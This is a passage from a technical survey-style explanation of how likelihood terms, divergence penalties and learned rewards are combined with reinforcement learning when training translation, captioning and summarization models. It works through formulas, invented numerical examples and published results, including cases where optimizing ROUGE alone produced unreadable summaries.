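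A test on new problems avoids that bias. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained only on reward solved hardly more problems than the pretrained model when each had 2,048 attempts per problem. A model trained with Prefix-RFT solved two more of the 30 problems in each year, a gain of 6.67 percentage points.

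## Keeping a likelihood term in the loss: Google's translation system

By the end of MIXER's schedule, likelihood training covers at most one word of each text. Training on a weighted sum of the likelihood and reward losses instead keeps the likelihood loss on every word throughout reward training. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, applied this design to a translator trained on 36 million English-French sentence pairs, compared with the 153,000 German-English pairs in the MIXER experiments.

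### Likelihood until convergence, then both losses

The network had eight recurrent layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Wu and colleagues first trained it by likelihood until it stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English to French. They then continued with a mixed objective:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = 0.017\, L_{\text{likelihood}} + L_{\text{reward}}$$

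This second stage ran until BLEU on the development set stopped rising, after about three more days and 400,000 updates. The stated reason for the likelihood term was to stabilize training. The two losses are on different scales, so the likelihood term has more influence than its weight of 0.017 suggests.

The program sampled 15 translations of each sentence and used their mean reward as the baseline. If that mean includes the translation being scored, the baseline is not strictly independent of the sample, but this only shrinks the average gradient by one fifteenth and does not change its direction.

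### GLEU, a reward for single sentences

BLEU was designed for whole test sets and behaves badly on single sentences. Because it takes a geometric mean of four shares, a translation with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, however good it is otherwise. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a score they called GLEU. The program lists all sequences of one to four words in the output and in the reference, counts the matches $M$, and computes

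$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{M}{N_{\text{output}}},\ \frac{M}{N_{\text{reference}}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of sequences in each text. The first fraction is precision and the second is recall.

Suppose the output is "the cat sat" and the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The output contains six sequences (three single words, two pairs and one triple), and all six occur in the reference. The reference contains 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 sequences. Precision is 6/6, recall is 6/18, and GLEU is 0.33.

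Padding also lowers the score. "The cat sat on the mat on the mat" contains 30 sequences and matches all 18 in the reference, so recall is 1 but precision is 0.6, and GLEU is 0.6. A decoder trained on GLEU loses reward both for leaving out part of a sentence and for repeating part of it. *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (Shao, Feng and Chen, 2018) compared GLEU, BLEU and two-word precision as rewards when rerunning earlier methods on Chinese-English translation, and GLEU gave the best results.

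Researchers in grammar correction use a different metric that is also called GLEU, and scores on the two are not comparable. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, give its formula, which resembles BLEU but also uses the uncorrected sentence. It subtracts a match for every word sequence that the output shares with the uncorrected sentence but not with the reference. If a learner writes "he go home", the reference is "he goes home" and the system changes nothing, two of the three words match the reference. One match is subtracted for "go", so the one-word precision is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

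### Higher BLEU, unchanged human ratings

Wu and colleagues tested single models and ensembles, which combine the predictions of eight models. The single-model scores are averages over eight training runs.

| | Likelihood only | After reward refinement |
|---|---|---|
| English to French, single model, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English to German, single model, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English to French, ensemble, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
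| English to German, ensemble, BLEU | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| English to French, ensemble, human rating | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Refinement raised BLEU by almost one point in French. In German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the development set but did not improve it on the test set.

People fluent in both languages compared translations of 500 sentences side by side and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). An older phrase-based system received 3.87 and the human reference translations 4.82. Refinement with reinforcement learning left the Google system's rating practically unchanged, although its BLEU score had risen by 0.81.

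Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a BLEU gain of 0.81 may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The likelihood-trained ensemble beat the phrase-based system, which scored 37.0 in BLEU, by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. As a rough estimate, the same ratio would make a gain of 0.81 BLEU points worth about 0.14 rating points. The paper gives no standard errors for the ratings, so it is unclear whether 500 sentences are enough to detect a difference of that size.

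This result made Wu and colleagues doubt that reward refinement improved anything except BLEU, so they left it out of their experiments on Google's production data. The production models were trained by likelihood alone and closed 58 to 87 percent of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based system and human translators on six language pairs.

Raters did notice an improvement in grammar correction. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model with maximum likelihood for 600,000 updates and then with reinforcement learning for another 600,000, using the grammar version of GLEU as the reward. The resulting model scored 53.98 GLEU on the test set, compared with 52.75 for a model trained only with maximum likelihood. Workers on Mechanical Turk ranked the outputs of competing systems, and a statistical model converted the rankings into a quality score, which rose from −0.110 to 0.111. Human corrections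 scored 1.565, so the improvement was modest. Still, a small gain on an automatic score can correspond to better text when the score suits the task.

### Overlap with better decoding

Some of the BLEU gain was available without reward training. Plain beam search ranks translations by total log-probability. Every additional word makes the total more negative, so the search favors translations that are too short. Wu and colleagues corrected this by ranking each translation $y$ of a source $x$ by

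$$s(y, x) = \frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\left(\frac{5 + |y|}{6}\right)^{a}} + b \sum_{i} \log \min(A_i, 1)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the translation and $A_i$ is the total attention that the decoder gave to source word $i$ while writing it. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two corrections.

With $a = 0.2$, a five-word candidate's log-probability of −5.0 is divided by 1.11, which gives a score of −4.51. A ten-word candidate's log-probability of −5.3 is divided by 1.20, which gives −4.41, so the longer candidate now ranks first. The other correction penalizes a translation that skips part of the source. With $b = 0.2$, a source word that received a total attention of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.46.

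Comparing the best settings with plain beam search on the English-French development set gives these BLEU scores:

| | Plain beam search | Tuned decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| After reward refinement | 32.0 | 32.2 |

Reward refinement adds 1.7 points with plain beam search but only 0.8 with tuned decoding. Together, refinement and tuned decoding add 1.9 points, rather than the 2.8 they would add if their effects were independent. Wu and colleagues attribute the overlap to the GLEU reward, which falls when a translation omits or repeats material. In their view, the refined model has therefore already learned to cover the whole source sentence. A researcher who tests reward training with a poorly tuned decoder will therefore overestimate its benefit.

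### Testing the likelihood term in actor-critic training

The Google experiments cannot show what the likelihood term contributed. Wu and colleagues reported no refinement run on reward alone, so there is no evidence that such a run would have been unstable or produced worse translations. During refinement, they also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. There was no control run that continued likelihood training with dropout off, so some of the gain could have come from switching it off.

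Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, tested reward training with and without a likelihood term. Their method uses two networks, an actor that generates the translation and a critic that estimates the expected remaining score if the actor chooses a given word next and samples the rest. The critic receives the human translation as input, which is acceptable because only the actor is needed at test time.

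Where REINFORCE grades only the sampled words, the actor-critic method grades every word in the vocabulary at each step. With a likelihood term, the gradient is

$$\nabla L \approx -\sum_{t} \sum_{w} Q_t(w)\, \nabla p_\theta(w \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) \;-\; 0.1 \sum_{t} \nabla \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

where $Q_t(w)$ is the critic's estimate for word $w$. The estimates are less noisy than the reward for a single sample, but they are biased whenever the critic is wrong. Bahdanau and colleagues warm-started both networks. They trained the actor by likelihood, then trained the critic on the actor's output while the actor stayed fixed, and finally trained the two together.

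They added the likelihood term because the actor tended to become deterministic too early, which made its gradient vanish. In an invented example with three words, the critic's estimates for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the actor gives A a probability of 0.998 and the others 0.001 each. B has the highest estimate, but the gradient on its logit is its probability times its advantage over the average estimate, or 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If B is also the word in the human reference, a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.999, or about 0.1. This is a thousand times as much, so the likelihood term can correct a confident mistake that the reward barely changes.

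The main comparison used German-English translation, with a weight of 0.1 on the likelihood term. It also included a version of REINFORCE that takes its baseline from the critic.

| Training | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 25.82 | 27.56 |
| Actor-critic | 27.27 | 27.75 |
| Actor-critic with likelihood term | 27.49 | 28.53 |
| REINFORCE with critic | 27.42 | 27.75 |
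| REINFORCE with critic and likelihood term | 27.70 | 28.30 |

With greedy decoding, reward training accounts for most of the improvement, and the likelihood term adds only 0.2 to 0.3 points. With beam search, reward training alone gains just 0.19 points over likelihood training, but adding the likelihood term raises the gain to 0.97 for actor-critic and 0.74 for REINFORCE. This is possibly because beam search needs sensible probabilities for several alternatives at each step, which a nearly deterministic actor does not provide. Bahdanau and colleagues did not test this explanation.

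They also trained the networks to restore sentences in which random characters had been replaced. The likelihood term lowered the error rate of both reward methods by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points in every combination of two sentence lengths and two levels of corruption. The tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs, so any single difference could be noise, but the likelihood term improved results in all twelve translation and spelling comparisons. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) describes a later actor-critic method that also continued likelihood training to prevent divergence.

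In another experiment, they switched directly from likelihood training to REINFORCE with a simple baseline, instead of following MIXER's gradual schedule. They used MIXER's German-English data and a similar network. BLEU under greedy decoding reached 20.92, about the same as MIXER's 20.73. A direct switch can therefore work, although their likelihood model started 1.6 points higher than MIXER's, so REINFORCE gained only 1.6 points compared with MIXER's 3.0. With beam search, the direct switch lowered BLEU slightly, from 21.46 to 21.35.

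### Minimum risk training and its hidden likelihood term

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compared many candidate translations of the same sentence. Starting from a likelihood-trained model, their program samples up to 100 translations, removes duplicates and adds the human translation. It gives each candidate $y$ in this set $S$ a weight

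$$w(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

and minimizes the weighted average loss, or risk, where the loss is the negative of a BLEU score smoothed for single sentences. Written with the reward $R(y)$ instead of the loss, the gradient of the risk is

$$-\alpha \sum_{y \in S} w(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar{R}\bigr)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the weighted average reward. This is close to REINFORCE with a baseline built in, and Sakaguchi and colleagues show that the gradient is a special case of the policy gradient.

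Shen and colleagues illustrate the objective with three candidates that have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average reward is 0.5. Training raises the probability of the first candidate and lowers that of the second. It does not directly raise or lower the probability of the third, because its reward equals the average. Changing the weights to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 would raise the average to 0.83.

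The loss has no separate likelihood term, but the human translation is always in the set and always has the highest reward. Whenever the candidates differ, the gradient therefore includes a push towards the human text, as in likelihood training. The constant $\alpha$, which Shen and colleagues set to 0.005, keeps that push from disappearing. If the model gives the human translation a log-probability 20 lower than that of a typical sample, its weight is 90 percent of the sample's, compared with about two billionths if $\alpha$ were 1. Shen and colleagues reported no run without the human translation, so its contribution is unknown, but they found that raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 sharply lowered BLEU.

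On five Chinese-English test sets, minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points. BLEU rose much less for English to French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggested that the gains differed because the Chinese-English sets have four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese and English are less closely related than the other pairs. Two evaluators compared 100 Chinese-English translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred minimum risk training in 54 percent of cases and likelihood training in 22 percent, and the other preferred them in 53 and 25 percent.

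Shao and colleagues reproduced only a small part of the Chinese-English gain. On the 2003 test set, Shen and colleagues had raised BLEU from 33.73 to 40.93. Shao and colleagues started from a similar score, 33.95, but reached only 34.89 with their own implementation of the method. Their average gain was about 0.7 points, compared with about 0.55 for REINFORCE. The cause of the gap between the two studies is uncertain, because Shao and colleagues trained on half as many sentence pairs and the method's sensitivity to $\alpha$ makes it easy to tune badly.

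The choice of reward also mattered. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, a score based on the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, TER on the development set fell from 60.85 to 53.83, but BLEU also fell slightly, from 30.48 to 30.14. Training on BLEU improved both scores and lowered TER further, to 53.48. Because minimum risk training shows such differences between metrics, researchers later used it to study the metrics themselves, as in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023).

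### Putting the reward into the training targets

Four members of the Google team also worked on RAML, the method that Ding and Soricut later used for comparison. It never samples from the model during training. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, kept the ordinary likelihood loss but replaced each human text with a randomly altered version. The program draws a target $y$ with probability

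$$q(y \mid y^*) = \frac{\exp(R(y, y^*)/\tau)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(R(y', y^*)/\tau)}$$

where $R(y, y^*)$ measures how close $y$ is to the human text and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far the targets stray from it. At a temperature near zero, the program always draws the human text, and the method becomes plain likelihood training.

In the translation experiments, the reward was minus the number of words changed. At a temperature of 0.85, any particular sentence with one changed word is 0.31 times as likely as the original human sentence, and any particular sentence with two changes is 0.10 times as likely. But a vocabulary of 80,000 words allows so many altered sentences that the model rarely trains on the original.

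The distribution $q$ stays fixed throughout training, so the program can prepare the targets in advance and start training from random parameters. The method needs no baseline. Norouzi and colleagues estimate that sampling from the model, as reward training requires, can double the time it takes to compute a gradient.

They also showed that reward training with a bonus for varied output minimizes the KL divergence $D(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Their method minimizes the same divergence in the opposite direction, $D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$. Both are smallest when the model matches $q$ exactly. When the model is too simple to match it, their method spreads probability too widely, which is the bias of likelihood training that Huszár described.

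For English to French, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at the best temperature. The gain was larger in a speech recognition test, where the average error rate over four runs fell from 22.18 to 19.89 percent.

The translation reward was crude because every changed word lowered it by the same amount, whatever the replacement. The model therefore learned no more from the targets about which wrong words are better than it would have from plain likelihood training. The improvement may come largely from noise in the training text, as some of the gain from scheduled sampling did. Norouzi and colleagues left sampling by BLEU to future work. Ding and Soricut objected that the method ignores the model's own probabilities and does not address exposure bias.

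All four methods have English-to-French results on data from the 2014 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. The table gives their BLEU scores with beam search.

| Method | Role of the reward | Role of the human text | Likelihood only | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mixed objective | Grades sampled translations | Separate likelihood term, weight 0.017 | 38.95 | 39.92 |
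| Minimum risk training | Ranks up to 100 samples | One of the ranked candidates | 29.88 | 31.30 |
| Actor-critic with likelihood term | Trains a critic that grades each word | Separate likelihood term, weight 0.1, and input to the critic | 30.71 | 31.13 |
| Reward-augmented likelihood | Sets the probability of each altered target | Starting point for the targets | 36.50 | 36.91 |

The gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the networks differed and two of the groups trained on 12 million sentence pairs while the other two used 36 million. The gains also depend on the decoding method. The actor-critic gain in the table is 0.4 points, but it was 1.5 with greedy decoding.

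## Keeping a likelihood term in the loss: news summarization

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) compared the mixed objective with training on the reward alone, which the Google experiments had not done. They trained a news summarizer by likelihood, then continued its training in two ways, once on the reward alone and once on a weighted sum of the likelihood and reward losses. The reward-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of the three models, but human raters found its summaries by far the hardest to read.

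### Self-critical training

Paulus and colleagues took their reward loss from image captioning. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had looked for a simpler baseline than MIXER's learned predictor and used the score of the model's own greedy output. With $y$ as the sampled caption and $\hat{y}$ as the greedy one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \bigl(R(\hat{y}) - R(y)\bigr) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

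When the sampled caption scores higher than the greedy one, the difference in brackets is negative, so minimizing the loss makes every sampled word more probable. The greedy baseline requires only one extra pass through the decoder.

Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr, the captioning score, as the reward. Under greedy decoding, self-critical training raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3 (on a scale multiplied by 100), compared with 104.9 for MIXER. With a stronger network and four runs per method, self-critical training averaged 113.8 (standard deviation 0.3), and REINFORCE with a learned baseline averaged 113.2 (standard deviation 0.2). The self-critical baseline improved the score only slightly, but it removed the need to train a predictor.

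Experiments by Rennie and colleagues also help to answer whether a model with a warm start still needs a gradual change from likelihood to reward, a question Ranzato and colleagues had left open. Rennie and colleagues first moved the boundary between the two by one word per epoch, as in MIXER, and later found that switching directly was faster and gave equal or better scores. This result is for captions, which are usually a single short sentence.

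At first, however, the program left the end-of-sentence symbol out of the CIDEr calculation, and much of the gain came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the symbol as a word, which greatly lowered the reward for an unfinished sentence. This required no likelihood term, but they had to notice the fragments and work out why the reward favored them.

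Captioning researchers kept the two-stage procedure and changed the baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy score with another baseline and reported better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) describes likelihood training followed by self-critical training on CIDEr, with the mean reward of several candidate captions as the baseline. Wu and colleagues had already used this kind of baseline for translation.

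### The summarizer and its mixed loss

Paulus and colleagues worked mainly with CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short summaries from the two outlets' websites. They trained on 287,113 articles. After truncation, the average article was 632 words long and the average summary was 53 words, about five times the length of the headlines in the MIXER experiments.

Earlier encoder-decoders often repeated phrases in summaries of this length, so Paulus and colleagues added several countermeasures. One attention mechanism reduced the weight of article words that the decoder had already attended to. Another let the decoder look back at its own earlier states. At test time, the program used beam search, keeping five partial summaries, and blocked any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary, because human summaries almost never contain such repeats.

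The first stage was likelihood training with scheduled sampling at a fixed rate, with a quarter of the input words coming from the decoder itself. The best model from this stage was the starting point for both kinds of reward training, which used ROUGE-L as the reward and a learning rate ten times lower. The mixed objective was

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\, L_{\text{reward}} + (1 - \gamma)\, L_{\text{likelihood}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

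The Google system uses the same kind of sum. Paulus and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a correction for the different sizes of the two losses, so its value does not mean that likelihood supplied only 0.16 percent of the training signal.

An invented example shows one update. The program samples a summary with a ROUGE-L of 0.42, while the greedy summary scores 0.38. The reward loss is then −0.04 times the log-probability of the sampled summary. Suppose that one of the sampled words had a probability of 0.10. The reward term's gradient on the logit of that word is

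$$0.9984 \times 0.04 \times (0.10 - 1) = -0.036$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the logit rises. The likelihood term separately feeds the decoder the human summary. If a word there had a probability of 0.05, the gradient on its logit is

$$0.0016 \times (0.05 - 1) = -0.0015$$

and that logit rises too, by much less. If the sampled summary had scored 0.30, the margin would have been −0.08 and training would have lowered the probability of all its words. If it had scored 0.38, the reward term would have had no effect, and the model would have learned only from the human summary.

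Paulus and colleagues argued that a language model, which estimates the probability of each word from the words before it, captures readability better than ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Likelihood training produces such a model, except that its estimates also depend on the article. They therefore expected the likelihood term to keep the summaries natural while the reward term raised ROUGE scores.

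### ROUGE scores and human ratings

To compare the models, Paulus and colleagues picked 100 test articles at random and recruited raters on Mechanical Turk. The raters saw the article, the human summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing where each summary came from. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

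The ROUGE scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the full test set. ROUGE-1 counts single words.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reward training alone raised ROUGE-L, its training target, by 3.59 points but lowered readability ratings by 2.58. Combining reward and likelihood training raised ROUGE-L by only 1.41 points but produced the highest ratings for both readability and relevance. The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, even though raters liked it least.

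The same comparison on articles and abstracts from the *New York Times* gave these scores:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.26 | 27.43 | 40.41 |
| Reward only | 47.22 | 30.51 | 43.27 |
| Mixture | 47.03 | 30.72 | 43.10 |

On this dataset, the mixture kept 94 percent of the ROUGE-L gain, compared with 39 percent on CNN/Daily Mail. The abstracts are shorter, averaging 40 words, so the two kinds of training may diverge less. Paulus and colleagues collected no ratings for this data, so it is unknown whether the reward-only summaries were also hard to read.

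### The Jenson Button summaries

One CNN/Daily Mail article is about Jenson Button, a Formula One driver who missed his 100th race for McLaren because of a fault in his car. The reward-only model's summary begins with a sentence copied almost word for word from the article and ends with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The mixed model's summary, which consists of complete sentences, scored 44.00, and the likelihood model's scored 41.58.

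The middle of the reward-only summary shows how ROUGE can favor bad text. In the human summary, Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of Mercedes team-mate Nico Rosberg at ..." The model wrote "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." Eight of those words, from "has" to "at", occur in the same order in the human sentence, and ROUGE-L gives credit for all of them. But the model's first sentence is incomplete, and the claim is about the wrong driver, since Button never started the race.

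The mixed summary is readable but wrong. It describes Button as somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", but in the article 11 is the number of races since Hamilton and Rosberg collided in Belgium. The likelihood term trains the model to write sentences like a journalist's, and these can be fluent but false.

The researchers selected this single example, but they reported that short, truncated sentences near the end were the most common readability problem in the reward-only output. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Both rewards led to badly formed endings, as the captioning reward did before Rennie and colleagues corrected it.

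### Strengths and gaps of the comparison

Both reward-trained models started from the same likelihood-trained parameters, so a warm start is not enough to prevent degenerate text. The two runs differed in whether the likelihood term stayed in the loss, and their readability scores differed by 2.86 points on a ten-point scale. With 500 ratings per model, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

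The mixture's lead over the likelihood model is much less certain. It was 0.28 points in readability and 0.31 in relevance, and Paulus and colleagues reported no confidence intervals. If the readability difference varied across the 100 articles with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the mean would be 0.15, and a lead of 0.28 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Some of the lead could also come from additional training, because no control run continued likelihood training at the lower learning rate.

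They reported results for only one mixture weight, so these experiments do not show how much the outcome depends on it. A much larger likelihood weight might have removed the ROUGE gain, and a smaller one might have let the fragments return.

The ban on repeated three-word sequences also complicates the ratings. It applied to all three models at test time but not during training. It may have hidden repetition that raters would otherwise have penalized. It may also have made the reward-only model look worse, since a decoder that cannot use the most probable word has to continue with a less probable one, which could lead to fragments. Paulus and colleagues reported no ratings without the ban. The ban also weakened the match between training and testing that self-critical training is supposed to provide, because the baseline came from greedy decoding while the final summaries came from beam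 search with the ban.

### The same mixture in 2018

Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization*, used the mixed objective in a summarizer that divides a long article among several encoders. They also pretrained by likelihood and gave the same reason for keeping the likelihood term. They tried reward weights of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, then used 0.97, which gave the best gains in almost all of their multi-encoder models.

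Their main change to the reward was to score each sentence separately. If $o_1, \dots, o_q$ are the sentences written so far, sentence $q$ earns

$$R(o_q) = R(o_1, \dots, o_q) - R(o_1, \dots, o_{q-1})$$

where $R$ on the right is the ROUGE score of the partial summary. Suppose that ROUGE is 0.20 after one sentence, 0.33 after two and 0.34 after three. The rewards are then 0.20, 0.13 and 0.01, so a useless last sentence no longer shares the credit for a good beginning. Ding and Soricut had split ROUGE in a similar way, word by word.

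Adding the reward term to their best three-encoder model raised ROUGE-L from 36.03 to 37.92 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 41.06 to 42.33 on the *New York Times* data. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 also rose on both. Their human evaluations tested the value of using several encoders. The single-encoder model in their published examples was also trained on a mixture of likelihood and reward, and there was no reward-only model, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether the likelihood term was necessary.

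Two other groups added new rewards to ROUGE in the same year. According to Shi and colleagues, Pasunuru and Bansal rewarded summaries for covering the important information and for following logically from the article. The Button summaries lacked this logical consistency. To make summarizers copy less, Kryściński and colleagues rewarded word sequences that did not occur in the article, with an adjustment for length.

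A reward for novelty can also favor broken sentences, since they may contain sequences that no article has. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, compared several automatic scores with the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Novelty correlated slightly negatively with readability (−0.13) and relevance (−0.10). The rated summaries included the reward-only model's fragments, which may partly explain the result.

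### Rewards based on questions and ratings

ROUGE did little better in the same check. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.13 with human ratings of readability and 0.18 with ratings of relevance, where 1 means that the score ranks summaries exactly as people do and 0 means no relationship. Scialom and colleagues therefore built a reward from question answering. Their program hides a name in a sentence from the article, such as "Bahrain" in a sentence about where Hamilton won. A separate question-answering model then predicts the missing name from the summary alone.

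One version of the score measures the overlap between the question-answering model's answer and the correct one. Another uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This second version correlated only weakly with readability (0.33) and relevance (0.31), but clearly better than ROUGE did. Scialom and colleagues suggested that the score captures some readability because the model learned from ordinary prose and has to find the answer in the summary's text.

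They then fitted a formula to part of the human ratings from the earlier study, with the geometric mean of readability and relevance as the target:

$$R = 0.8576\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.274\,\text{QA}_{\text{confidence}} + 0.6413\,\text{QA}_{\text{overlap}}$$

For comparison, they also trained one model on ROUGE-L alone and another on the same three scores with equal weights. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 new articles.

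| Model | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human summaries | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training on ROUGE-L reduced readability even more than Paulus and colleagues had seen. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. Yet Scialom and colleagues wrote that all their reward-trained models used the mixed objective. If so, a likelihood term does not reliably prevent degenerate text. But they did not report the weight on the reward for the ROUGE-L run, and if it was close to 1, the likelihood term may have been too weak to help.

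The missing weight also makes it hard to credit the new reward with the whole recovery in readability from 2.14 to 6.96. Scialom and colleagues also tried a $\gamma$ of 0.9984 but chose 0.5 for the two models trained on question answering, and the larger likelihood share may account for some of the difference. The comparison between those two models is cleaner because they shared a $\gamma$. Fitting the reward to human ratings raised readability from 5.94 to 6.96, with almost no change in relevance.

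The fitted reward improved relevance by 0.39 points over likelihood training, a significant gain, while the small fall in readability was not significant. The question-answering scores can be computed without a human summary, so Scialom and colleagues could also train on articles that lacked one. When half of the training data was the test articles, without their reference summaries, relevance rose to 6.80 and readability was 6.89. With validation articles instead, relevance was 6.75, but readability fell to 6.40.

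### Learning the reward from human comparisons

The fitted formula had only three coefficients. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to predict which summaries people prefer. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, describes their procedure, which used posts from the discussion site Reddit:

1. Generate several summaries of a post with different models, show a person two of them, and record which one the person prefers.
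2. Train a reward model $r$ that reads a post and a summary and returns a number. Training maximizes $\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$, where the function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability.
3. Train the summarizer on the reward model's scores with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each change.

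A difference of 2 between the scores corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the first summary, and equal scores correspond to 0.5.

The summarizer again began with likelihood training on human summaries, but its later loss had no term like the one in the Paulus model. Stiennon and colleagues put a divergence penalty into the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{likelihood}}(y \mid x)}$$

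Here $p_{\text{likelihood}}$ comes from the summarizer as it was before reward training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose reward training makes each token in a 20-token string 7.4 times as probable as it was under the original summarizer. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the log ratio for the whole string is about 40. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty subtracts about 2 points from the reward. Training still favors the string only if the reward model overrates it by more than this penalty.

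The likelihood term is computed on human summaries, where every word follows well-written text, so it doesn't directly correct what the model writes after a bad sentence of its own, which is where the Button summary went wrong. The divergence penalty is computed on the model's own samples, including the bad ones, but it only pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself, including that version's errors, while the likelihood term continues to train the model on human writing.

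According to Cao, people preferred the resulting summaries to the human reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the model trained by likelihood alone. Training on ROUGE had worked less well in the Paulus experiments, where the reward alone made summaries worse and the mixture improved them only slightly. But the newer summarizer differed in its network and data as well as its reward. It is also impossible to tell from the two percentages how much of the improvement came from the learned reward and how much from the penalty.

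Researchers can also use both safeguards together, as Liu and colleagues did in 2025 in their unified fine-tuning loss for mathematical reasoning.

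## Setting the weight of the likelihood term

Wu and colleagues gave the likelihood loss a weight of 0.017 in Google's translator, and Paulus and colleagues gave it 0.0016 in their news summarizer. The reward therefore has about 59 times the weight of likelihood in the translator and 624 times in the summarizer. But the weight is only one of several numbers that multiply the reward gradient, so these ratios could understate the effect of likelihood in both systems, and the summarizer may not depend on the reward ten times more heavily than the translator does.

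### From nominal to effective weights

Call the likelihood weight $\lambda$ and the reward weight $\omega$. In the gradients on the logits, $\lambda$ multiplies the likelihood part, while both $\omega$ and the margin $R(y) - b$ multiply the reward part. For words of similar probability, the two gradients are otherwise about the same size, so the effective ratio per word is roughly

$$\frac{\omega\,|R(y) - b|}{\lambda}$$

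ROUGE and Google's GLEU both run from 0 to 1, and a sampled text usually scores close to the baseline. If a summary differs from its baseline by 0.02, the summarizer's ratio of 624 to 1 becomes about 12 to 1. If a translation differs by 0.1, the translator's ratio of 59 to 1 becomes about 6 to 1. With these invented gaps, the tenfold difference between the two systems shrinks to a factor of two.

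| Gap between reward and baseline | Translator, nominal 59 to 1 | Summarizer, nominal 624 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 to 1 | 62 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
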